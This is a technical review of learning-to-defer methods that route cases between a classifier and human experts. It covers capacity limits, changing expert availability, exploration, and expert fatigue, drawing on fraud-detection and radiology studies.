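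where $H_j$ is analyst $j$'s capacity. (The published equation has "arg min", but the text describes a maximum.) The experiments used the stricter version in which each analyst receives exactly $H_j$ cases.

For example, three films are waiting, and doctors A and B each have time for one. The classifier can take any number.

| Film | Classifier | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 95% |
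| 2 | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 85% |

B is the best choice for every film, so the unconstrained rule would send her all three, but she can read only one. The next-best rule takes the films in order and gives film 1 to B, film 2 to A and film 3 to the classifier, for an expected $0.95+0.75+0.50=2.20$ correct answers. The best plan gives film 1 to the classifier, film 2 to A and film 3 to B, for an expected $0.80+0.75+0.85=2.40$. B is least accurate on film 3, but the best plan gives it to her because the alternatives for that film are much worse.

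Alves and colleagues solve the problem with CP-SAT, Google's general-purpose solver, and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. They warn that the time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size. However, with only these two kinds of limit, this is a transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming can solve exactly and quickly.

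A plan like this can also take the form of prices. If the department subtracts 7 percentage points from A's accuracy and 25 from B's, then sends each film to the highest result, it gets the same assignment. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the best rule under long-run limits always has this form:

$$\text{choose the option } a \text{ with the highest } \mu_a(x)-\lambda_a$$

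Here $\mu_a(x)$ is the chance that option $a$ is right on case $x$, and $\lambda_a$ is the option's "shadow price", which rises as its time becomes scarcer. With two options, the rule amounts to ranking cases by the gap in accuracy between the options and giving the top cases to one option.

A department can assign each film as it arrives, without waiting for a full batch, by subtracting a penalty from each expert's estimated accuracy. Wu and colleagues calculate the penalty by keeping a running total for each expert and multiplying it by a constant. If B should receive a quarter of the films, her total rises by 0.75 whenever she gets one and falls by 0.25 whenever she doesn't, but never below zero. This controls her share over the long run but not within a given hour, so she could still get twelve films in a row. The target shares are also fixed, so the department would have to reset them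 whenever somebody went home.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system accounts for the backlog of cases awaiting review. It defers only if the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the penalties for a review and for the extra waiting it will cause for later cases. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the backlog brought no benefit when the experts finished every review before the next question arrived, but it was essential for good results when they were slower. The method treats the experts as interchangeable and always right, so it cannot choose which expert should review a case.

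### How much planning gained in the fraud tests

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public data set of one million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared these. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the first model's score, which is more realistic than simulating analysts who have perfect knowledge of a few classes. The training data had about 2,900 answers per analyst.

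There were six scenarios, with different numbers of flagged cases and different costs for rejecting an honest customer. The main rival was one-vs-all with the next-best rule whenever an analyst was full. These are the costs of mistakes per 100 cases in the two scenarios with the middle cost setting, where missing one fraud costs 1:

| Assignment | Fewer cases flagged | More cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
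| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all, then next best | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across the six scenarios, DeCCaF's cost was 6% to 15% lower than one-vs-all's. In one scenario, Alves and colleagues could not tell whether DeCCaF was better than one-vs-all or even random assignment.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from planning, because DeCCaF differs from one-vs-all both in using one model for the whole team and in assigning the batch as a whole, and neither change was tested alone. In the two scenarios where wrongly rejecting a customer carried the smallest penalty, neither method's model did better than chance at ranking cases by how likely an analyst was to be right. DeCCaF still beat one-vs-all by 15% in one of them, so that advantage cannot have come from predicting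 where each analyst would err.

The experiments also test absence only mildly. Capacities varied around an equal share with a standard deviation of 20%, and no expert was completely absent. DeCCaF can accept a capacity of zero without retraining, but losing a team's only specialist in some kind of fraud would be a harder test.

### Learning while experts come and go

DeCCaF needs a history for every analyst before it can plan. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), by Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, starts with no history and learns the classifier and the deferral rule together while the system is in use. Each round has four steps:

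1. A case arrives, and the system sees which experts are available.
2. It chooses one of the possible labels or one of the available experts.
3. It learns only whether that choice was right, and what it cost.
4. It updates its scores.

The system gets a severe form of bandit feedback. If it answers "pneumonia" and is wrong, it does not receive the true diagnosis. The cases and the roster can follow any pattern that doesn't depend on the system's choices. A doctor who goes home early because the system sent her too many X-rays would break this condition.

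A system that always took the option with the highest score might never discover that another was better. Dang and colleagues therefore make it choose at random some of the time, which researchers call exploration. If $\gamma_t$ is the exploration rate in round $t$ and there are $k$ options, each option has the probability

$$q_t(a)=(1-\gamma_t)\,\mathbb{I}[a\text{ has the top score}]+\frac{\gamma_t}{k}$$

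The options include the labels, so a random choice can be a random diagnosis.

In their main theorem, the exploration rate is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. At round 1,000 this is 10%, so with four diagnoses and three doctors on duty, each of the seven options gets 1.4% of the cases through random choice. The update weights each right answer by one divided by its probability, so a right answer from a doctor whom the system chose against its own ranking gets a weight of 70. The budgeted method of DeSalvo and colleagues uses the same weighting, and they name changing availability as a possible extension of their work. The exploration rate falls slowly, to 2.2% at round 100,000, by which time the system has made about 3,200 random choices.

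### Leaving absent experts out of the update

The training loss requires the scores of all available options to add up to zero, and the set of available options changes from case to case. Before each update, the algorithm subtracts the average score of the available options from each of them. Take the pneumonia film from earlier, with doctor B away:

| Option | Stored score | Score used while B is away |
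|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0 | −1 |
| Doctor A | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor B (absent) | 1 | not used |

This projection keeps the four available options in the same order, so it never changes a decision. It only makes the scores meet the loss's requirement. The loss, not the projection, preserves B's record, because it excludes the scores of absent experts. If the system answers "pneumonia" and is right, the update raises the score for pneumonia, lowers those for normal and doctor A, and leaves B's unchanged for when she returns.

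The one exception is that the algorithm also limits the overall size of its weights. If an update pushes them past the limit, the algorithm shrinks all of them in proportion, including B's. This preserves the order of the scores at that moment but slightly weakens what the system had learned about her.

### What the regret bounds promise

Regret here is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed set of linear scores, chosen in hindsight and applied each round to whoever was available. If $N$ is the number of labels plus the number of experts, $B$ the limit on the size of the weights and $\rho$ the limit on the size of the inputs, the expected regret after $T$ cases is

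$$O\big((BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}\big)$$

The bound assumes that the excess real loss is never larger than the excess surrogate loss. It also assumes that one fixed set of scores can achieve as low a surrogate loss as scores chosen separately for each case, which is unlikely to hold exactly for real data. Under these assumptions, the average regret per case shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

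The latest version of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* states this bound, but the abstract in the conference proceedings gives the simpler $O(N\,T^{2/3})$. The difference is large because the weights may need a limit of $B=N$ to represent the best scores. With that limit, doubling the number of options multiplies the newer bound by about 5.7 instead of 2. With seven options and 100,000 cases, the newer bound is at least 279,000, ignoring any unknown constant factor, although the total loss cannot exceed 100,000. The bound would become informative only with more than two million cases.

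Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate,

$$O\big(BN^{3/2}\rho\sqrt T+B^2N^3\rho^2\big)$$

for which a fourfold increase in cases is eventually enough to halve the average regret. The extra assumption is that the scores are concentrated. A label's ideal score is its probability, an expert's is one minus her expected cost, and on every case the best option must hold a share of at least $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total. The proceedings abstract calls this a low-noise condition.

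The condition is much stronger than its name suggests. The labels' probabilities add up to 1 and an expert's score is at most 1, so no expert can hold more than half of the total. The best option must therefore always be a label. With 100,000 cases, its share must be at least 99.7%, which leaves about 0.3% for all the available experts combined. The experts would have to be nearly always wrong or too expensive to ask. The $\sqrt T$ rate thus applies only to streams in which the system should never defer. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as theoretical and don't claim it holds in their experiments.

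### The Reuters test

Their main experiment used the first 100,000 documents from a collection of Reuters news stories on four topics. Each of three simulated experts was always right on two topics and guessed on the others, so overall they were right 62%, 61% and 50% of the time. In two of the three settings, each expert's chance of being available started at 70% and then drifted at random. In the hardest setting, the experts' specialities also drifted. The loss was about 0.09 for a right answer from an expert and 1 for any wrong answer.

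The system learned to send documents to experts who knew the topic, and with a fixed team its accuracy rose faster than that of random choice. Dang and colleagues report the results as curves over five runs. Their experiments used a slightly different algorithm from the one they analysed. It trained with AdaGrad, a common method that adapts the size of each step, and explored more, with a 32% chance of a random choice in round 1,000. That schedule results in about 6,100 random choices over the whole stream.

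Random choice is the only baseline described for this test. The most important missing baseline is a classifier that uses no experts. The experts' skill depends only on the topic, so a model that can tell which expert to ask can nearly tell the topics apart, and it might do as well without the experts. The test also lacks the next-best rule and the standard bandit methods for options whose availability changes.

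A second test, on noisy CIFAR-10 images with answers based on CIFAR-10H, included a stronger baseline, which used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise asked a random expert. The learned system was right on 65.2% of images and this baseline on 61.5%. But the learned system deferred about 95% of the images and, judging by the averages, was right on only about one in seven of those it classified itself. The baseline's classifier handled 45% of the images and was right on about 88% of them. Combining the baseline's threshold with the learned choice of expert would probably have beaten both. The team was also fixed in this test, so it doesn't show how the system handles changing availability.

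Montreuil and colleagues made the comparison missing from the Reuters test, but their task was predicting numbers, and their experts were simulated sensors and trained models. Experts left and returned during the study, which compared a method that corrects experts' answers with seven others. One of the seven, SleepingLinUCB, keeps a separate record for each expert and chooses only among those present. The correcting method's total cost was 2.7% to 7.5% lower on the four data streams. When they gave other routers the same ability to correct answers, a standard one did equally well on three of the four streams. Correcting answers therefore seems to have mattered more than how experts were chosen, and a simple bandit method that skips absent experts is a reasonable starting point.

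### What a newcomer costs

In the method of Dang and colleagues, a new doctor starts with scores of zero. If the system already has a good option for each film, it sends her films only when it explores by choosing at random. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and three doctors, including her. If she joins at round 1,000, the system must handle about 5,100 more films under the theoretical schedule before it has sent her 50. If she joins at round 100,000, it must handle about 16,700, because the exploration rate keeps falling and does not restart for a new arrival. A department could fix this by giving each doctor her own exploration rate, based on how many films she has read.

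In the first case, the system makes about 350 random choices while it collects the newcomer's 50 answers. If its usual choice is right 80% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, trying her out causes about 10 extra mistakes. In about 200 of the random choices, however, the system picks one of the four diagnoses at random. It is right only a quarter of the time, so these choices cause about 110 extra mistakes. Most of the harm therefore comes from assuming that the system never sees the true diagnosis and has to guess, an assumption many hospitals don't need. If a biopsy or a panel eventually supplies the diagnosis for every film, the classifier can learn from all of them, and only the choice of doctor needs exploration.

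Better starting information further reduces the losses from learning about a newcomer. She can answer a context set of old films before her first shift, which puts no patient at risk. Montreuil and colleagues start each new expert with an equal mix of two predictions, one learned from all the experts and one from her own record, and then shift the weight towards whichever has been more accurate. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) also models how experts' errors vary together, so one expert's answer updates the estimates for colleagues the system did not ask, including absent ones. The department can supply a starting estimate for a newcomer. This method has a regret guarantee without deliberate exploration, under conditions that include sufficiently accurate predictions, so a newcomer unlike her colleagues could still be a problem.

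Exploration can also target uncertainty. Montreuil and colleagues add a bonus to each expert's score that grows with the system's uncertainty about her, so the system tries a newcomer on cases where she could plausibly be the best choice. Capacity limits can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues note that if every expert has a target share of cases, each keeps receiving them and the system keeps learning about all the experts. The films each expert receives are not a random sample, however. A newcomer with a low estimate will mostly get films on which her estimated disadvantage is small, so the system may not discover her strengths on other films.

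### Whether random routing is acceptable in medicine

Choosing at random between two qualified doctors is easier to defend than having a machine give a random diagnosis when a better answer is available. Alves and colleagues point out that without a deferral system, cases go to members of a team at random anyway. If a department can't yet tell which of two doctors is better at a certain kind of film, choosing between them at random isn't expected to make the diagnosis worse. Once the estimates clearly favour one doctor, sending a patient's film to the other to learn more puts that patient at greater risk of a wrong diagnosis.

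Having the newcomer read some current films as a second reader avoids this. The usual doctor's answer is the one used, and the newcomer's is only added to her record. Unlike a context set of old films, these readings would show how well she reads current ones, although she may read differently if she knows her answer doesn't count.

When the main uncertainty is about the classifier's accuracy, the system can learn more by deferring more cases to experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses a deliberately low estimate of that accuracy until enough expert reviews have come in. This takes more of the experts' time but doesn't make patients less safe, as long as the experts are more reliable than the classifier. An overestimate would be worse because the system might then defer too few cases to get the reviews needed to correct it.

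Some random assignment may also be fairer to the experts. If a system sends the hardest cases to the strongest analyst, her record will look worse than it should, and a manager who compares raw error rates could penalise her for it. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time, to compare them on equal terms and to collect new training data in case their behaviour has changed.

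## When an expert's accuracy changes during use

A department can use random cases to detect that an analyst's accuracy has changed over months, but accuracy can also change within a working day. In the mammography study that Mou and colleagues cite, specificity fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. That drop would raise the number of false alarms on the study's 40 normal cases from about 7 to about 11.

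The original study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), does not show radiologists getting tired. It analysed 197 reading assessments, comparing different people at different hours. Each radiologist read 60 cases at conference workshops. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the researchers ruled out fatigue because the sessions did not resemble a normal working day. Specificity also recovered to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon before falling to 73.95% in the late afternoon.

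The researchers attribute this to a change in caution. Late-morning readers raised more false alarms, but the time of day had no significant effect on how many lesions they found. A deferral rule that counts every error equally would therefore take late-morning films away from a doctor who misses no more cancers than before. An earlier experiment, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011), assigned 69 radiologists to different hours and found no significant differences.

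In a study of real screening, however, experts became more accurate as they worked. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women at their own pace. As experts read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% because the experts raised fewer false alarms, while the share of cancers found did not change. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so the order of the patients cannot explain the improvement.

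Experience seems to matter too. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that the odds of recall rose by 11.5% an hour for radiologists with up to five years' experience reading three-dimensional mammograms, but not for more experienced ones. In a small test of ten radiologists, *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (Alshabibi, 2022) found that experienced readers improved towards the end of an unbroken session, while less experienced readers got worse. A deferral system that assumes everyone declines during a shift would therefore be wrong about many doctors.

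Among the 2,571 annotators of CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second hundred images. Nine of them had passed the attention checks. If every annotator had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would have produced about one such drop, and less accurate annotators would add a few more. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause.

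### A rule that depends on the time

Let $t$ be a case's position in the expert's session and $m_t$ her answer at that point. The best rule now defers when

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

Only the left side depends on time, because the rule assumes that the patients and the task stay the same.

Drift changes the deferral decision only if the expert's accuracy crosses the classifier's. On the film from the first section, the classifier is right 70% of the time. Suppose doctor B is right 90% of the time in the first half of her shift and 65% in the second. A rule that ignores time always defers to her, because her average accuracy is 77.5%. A rule that tracks her accuracy switches to the classifier at half-time and is right 80% of the time. If B's accuracy fell only to 75%, both rules would defer for the whole shift, so tracking the decline would not improve accuracy.

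### Learning an expert's usual pattern

Mou and colleagues built two versions of this rule, under the name EDA-L2D. The simpler one uses one classifier but has a separate deferral score for each position in the session, so a session of 50 cases has 50 deferral scores. They train each score with the usual softmax loss on the expert's answers at that position.

The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one case to the next. For each new case, the network updates this state using the case's features and whether the expert's last observed answer was right. The new state determines the deferral score. During training, the network receives the expert's result on every case, but in use her result is available only for cases the network defers. After a case it doesn't defer, it reuses her last observed result.

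Both versions are consistent if the model can represent the true probabilities, but they need a lot of data. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 900 sessions of 50 images, and a real doctor who worked one session a day would need about four years to provide as many answers. Mou and colleagues simulated the answers instead. They took three annotators with pronounced drift, smoothed each one's 200 answers into an accuracy curve, and drew new answers from the curve each time the network saw a session. Over 200 rounds of training, this produced nine million simulated answers per annotator.

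Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, and annotator 54 improved, declined and partly recovered. These are the system accuracies when the simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing:

| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
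| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points when it had no information about whether the expert had been right (last row). Its gain therefore came mostly from learning when in a session this annotator tends to fail, which the simpler rule had learned equally well.

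Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers, which is a useful check on the simulation because real answers depend on which images a person finds hard. The recurrent network beat the rule that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the test doesn't show that an annotator would falter at the same point in another session, which is what a department would rely on.

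The chest X-ray test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images with 14 possible findings. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of drift from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each resident's draft matched the final report. They first scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, from 69.5% to 88.5%. This drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%.

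With this exaggerated drift, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with separate scores and 0.836 with the recurrent network. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it. With a pattern from emergency-department residents, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of real radiologists' performance. For a hospital, the more informative result may be that the drift made no difference before they amplified it.

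In the third test, the system classified tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither, in sessions of ten. One simulated moderator became steadily less accurate, another warmed up and then tired, and the third improved with practice. The test was designed so that each moderator's accuracy crossed the classifier's, which was about 88%, so tracking the changes could help in all three cases. The recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 points over the rule that ignores time, and separate scores gained 0.4 to 1.2.

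### Late feedback and unexpected drift

A hospital often learns only days later whether a doctor was right, and some of its records are wrong. Mou and colleagues tested the effects of late, wrong and missing feedback on CIFAR-10 without retraining the network. For annotator 454, feedback normally added 0.36 points. It added 0.15 when results arrived only every ten cases, 0.27 when 30% of results were wrong, and 0.25 when the network received only a quarter of them. Delay reduced the gain most because the expert's accuracy may have changed since an old result. For the other two annotators, feedback never added as much as 0.05 points.

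Feedback should matter more when the expert departs from her usual pattern. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by up to 15 points for five cases. With the largest drop, feedback's value rose to between 0.20 and 0.58 points. Even so, the recurrent network withstood the drop no better than separate scores, which use no feedback. For annotator 1004, the network's lead over the rule that ignores time shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74, while that of separate scores shrank from 2.01 to 1.38.

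The recurrent network also had trouble with sessions longer than those in training. When annotator 54's accuracy over ten extra cases was 10 points lower than at the end of the training curve, the network did 1.6 points worse than the rule that ignores time. The other version reused its last score and stayed slightly ahead in every such test. A department with sessions of a regular length could therefore start with this simpler version. It could use the hour of the day as the position, which requires no recurrent network and no same-day feedback.

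### When the system stops asking

If a system overestimates a tired expert's accuracy, it keeps sending her cases, and her mistakes provide evidence it can use to correct the estimate. If it underestimates her accuracy, it stops deferring to her and gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Suppose B's accuracy falls to 65% before lunch, the system switches to the classifier, and B returns from her break at 90%. On 50 afternoon films like the earlier one, the classifier would get 35 right and B would get 45. The recurrent network's latest information about B is still her last observed result, which may well be a mistake. The network will start deferring to her again if its training data showed a recovery after lunch, but its inputs won't show an unusual recovery.

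The remedy is to test her on a few films. The department could send her the first ten and resume deferring if she reads at least eight correctly. If she has recovered, she passes 93% of the time, and the system gets about nine more films right over the afternoon than without the test. If she is still at 65%, she passes 26% of the time, and the system gets about one fewer right. The test is worthwhile if there is more than roughly a one in ten chance that she has recovered. It also requires the department to find out the same afternoon whether her readings were correct.

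Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals of this kind but did not test them. Their experiments with temporary dips don't settle the question, because the dips lasted only five cases and the network resumed deferring on a timetable it had learned. The random choices in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* would provide some evidence of recovery, but they become less frequent over time, so the system would detect later recoveries more slowly.

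Results from deferred cases can also mislead because the system tends to defer hard ones. Three mistakes in a row may mean that the doctor is tired or that the films were difficult. In principle, a recurrent network can tell these apart because its input also includes the films. It could not learn to do so from the simulated experts, because their accuracy depended only on their position in the session. Mou and colleagues add that a running record of an expert's mistakes could be used to monitor her, and they recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

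### Planning for fatigue that deferral causes

EDA-L2D treats drift as something that happens to the expert whatever the system does. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume instead that she tires because of the cases she receives. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases deferred so far, $n$, and models her accuracy as

$$w(n)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_1}\right)^2 & n\le n_1\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & n>n_1\end{cases}$$

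She starts at $w_0$, warms up to $w_{\text{peak}}$ after $n_1$ cases, and then declines towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is half complete at $n_2$ cases, and $k$ sets its steepness. One of the paper's example curves, in a session of 200 cases, gives these accuracies:

| Cases already deferred | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

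Suppose the expert has read 50 of the roughly 100 cases she will read in all, and the classifier is 80% sure of the next one. The classifier should keep this case, even though she would be right about it 98% of the time. An extra case now would move every later case one step further down the curve, so it would add only as much to her total of correct answers as a case at the end of the list. She is right about those cases 72% of the time, which is below the classifier's 80%.

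FALCON learns to account for such effects through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its decisions by trial and error to increase its reward. It receives the current case and the count, chooses the classifier or the expert, and earns a point for each right answer. Training also sets a lower and an upper limit on deferrals. A penalty on deferring rises if the system defers too often, and a second penalty encourages deferral if it defers too rarely. For example, limits of 55% and 65% leave the classifier with about 40% of cases. The published test procedure does not enforce these limits after training.

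Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, including L2D-Pop and Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer. FALCON's accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over every share of cases the classifier might handle itself instead of deferring, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best of the other methods. Its lead was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on Chaoyang (colon tissue images), MiceBone (bone images) and a set of photographs labelled by emotion.

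Planning probably did not produce most of this lead. The simulated expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases she has received, so the expected number she gets right depends on how many she is sent, not on which cases they are or when they arrive. The best plan is therefore to choose a number of cases and send her those on which the classifier is least reliable. A fixed confidence threshold would come close to this, though the number of cases it sends her would vary somewhat between sessions. At equal coverage, FALCON's advantage must come mainly from picking better cases for the classifier to keep.

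Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning, because a static method with the same memory layers did worse. But the static method also had a different training objective, so either difference could explain the result. Planning would matter more if fatigue reduced an expert's accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones, or if she could recover during a session.

### When the assumed curve is wrong

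FALCON doesn't need to know a new expert's exact curve. In each training session, Zhang and colleagues drew the curve at random from a range, with a final accuracy of 40% to 50% for CIFAR-100. They then tested the system on three specific kinds of expert, both with and without training on that kind. The figures are accuracy averaged over all shares of deferred cases:

| Expert | FALCON, trained on this kind | FALCON, trained on the general range | Best rival, trained on the general range |
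|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 71.7% | 67.5% |

Training on the wrong range lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. All three experts still followed the general form of the equation, so the result shows that FALCON tolerates errors in the equation's numbers but provides little evidence about errors in its shape. A further test used a curve measured in radiologists, whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms with no warm-up. FALCON again did best, but Zhang and colleagues say this curve closely resembles the normal fatigue they simulated.

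None of the tests included an expert who keeps improving, as the screening experts studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did. FALCON would keep predicting a decline for such an expert, because its inputs don't include whether the expert was right. The same design helps in hospitals, because the system can work without true labels during use.

The count is also a crude measure of tiredness. It rises by one for every deferred case, however difficult, and doesn't include anything else the doctor does that day. Zhang and colleagues reset it between sessions to represent a night's rest, but assume no recovery within a session. In the screening data, a 20-minute break moved the experts' recall rate partly back towards its starting level. A department could lower the count after each break, but it would have to measure by how much.

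### Tracking several experts through hidden states

As tested, EDA-L2D and FALCON each track one expert. L2D-SLDS, the method in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, tracks a whole team, but it predicts numbers rather than classes. In each round, it either issues its own forecast or incurs a penalty to use an expert's. It then receives the true outcome and, if it consulted an expert, that expert's forecast.

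The method splits an expert's error into the error of a fixed reference forecast, which is known once the outcome arrives, and the expert's disagreement with that forecast, which is known only if the system consults her. Both parts depend on hidden states that change from round to round: a shared state that affects all experts, a private state for each expert, and a regime that switches between patterns of behaviour.

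The shared state is what lets one answer reveal something about other experts. Suppose the disagreements of experts A and B each combine a common part with variance 4 and a private part with variance 1. Before the system asks anyone, it expects B to agree with the reference on average, with a variance of 5. It then asks A, whose forecast is 5 units above the reference. The standard formula for correlated quantities updates the estimate for B:

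$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{4}{5}\times5=4,\qquad \text{variance}=5-\frac{4^2}{5}=1.8$$

The system's estimate for B is now also about 4 units above the reference, although nobody consulted her. If the two experts had nothing in common, A's answer would not change the estimate for B.

The numbers in this calculation come from an archive of the outcomes and every expert's forecasts. The method fits several candidate models to the earlier part of the archive, then gives more weight to those that predict the later part well. During use, only the states, the regime probabilities and these weights change. Before each round, the system calculates the expected squared error of every available option, adds the expert's fee and picks the option with the lowest total.

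This rule never consults an expert just to learn about her, so the blind spot could return. The guarantees exclude it only under certain conditions. One guarantee requires the outcome to reveal whatever makes one expert better than another. This is plausible if every forecaster struggles in the same kind of weather, but a case's outcome doesn't reveal that one doctor slept badly. Another relies on the archive to rule out poor models in advance. Both measure regret against a rule with the same information as the system, so a rule that also missed the doctor's recovery would count as the best available.

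The tests used three public time series (Delhi, Jena and Melbourne), with four trained forecasting models as the experts. L2D-SLDS had a lower total cost than eight bandit methods on all three. Its cost on Jena was 2.502, which was 9.6% below the best rival's, while its leads on the other two were under 2%. Adding deliberate exploration made it worse, raising its cost on Jena to at least 2.766. On Delhi, where each consultation had a fee, it consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds, so that result reflects its own forecasts more than its choice of expert.

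Simulated data gave clearer evidence for the regimes. Modelling the switches cut the cost by 43% when the data switched between patterns, and raised it only from 0.114 to 0.116 when the data did not. Another test removed experts temporarily. On Jena, keeping an absent expert's state instead of resetting it lowered the cost by 0.3%, from 2.915 to 2.906. No test involved people, whose reliability may not follow the kind of states that suit weather-like series.

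### Which method suits which kind of drift

| | EDA-L2D | FALCON | L2D-SLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Later sessions resemble those in training | Accuracy rises, then falls, with the number of deferred cases | Hidden states fitted to past data still describe the experts |
| Data needed beforehand | The expert's answers throughout many sessions | True labels and a range of plausible fatigue curves | Past outcomes with every available expert's forecast |
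| Feedback during use | Results on deferred cases, though it works almost as well without them | None beyond a count of deferred cases | The outcome of every round and the consulted expert's forecast |
| Drift it can follow | Repeated patterns of any shape, including recovery after a break | Decline caused by deferral | Gradual or sudden change, especially when experts share it |
| Drift it may miss | Recovery at an unusual time while it isn't deferring | Improvement, recovery during a session and fatigue from other work | Private change in an expert whom it doesn't consult |

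Much of this won't work in radiology because diagnoses take too long to confirm. L2D-SLDS would need outcomes before the next decision, and EDA-L2D could not use results from the same day. Radiology systems could still use a timetable learned from past sessions or a count of the cases a doctor has read. Fraud teams that get quick confirmation from customers have more options, as do services that forecast demand or prices.

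For a team, Mou and colleagues propose keeping a separate hidden state for each expert, so that a tired doctor's films could go to a fresher colleague instead of the classifier. Tracking drift could then be worthwhile even when the tired doctor is still better than the classifier. Nobody has tested the proposal, and it would multiply the number of past sessions the department needs.

A department should first check whether its own doctors' accuracy changes enough to matter. If a doctor's specificity differs by 11 points between two periods, then by Hoeffding's inequality, films from about 250 healthy patients in each period are enough to tell with 95% confidence which period's is higher. At the median speed of 36 seconds per woman in the English screening data, a radiologist reads that many in two and a half hours. Follow-up has to confirm that the patients were healthy, but the department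 can get this from old records. If the doctor is better than the classifier in both periods, or worse in both, the department can keep its fixed rule.
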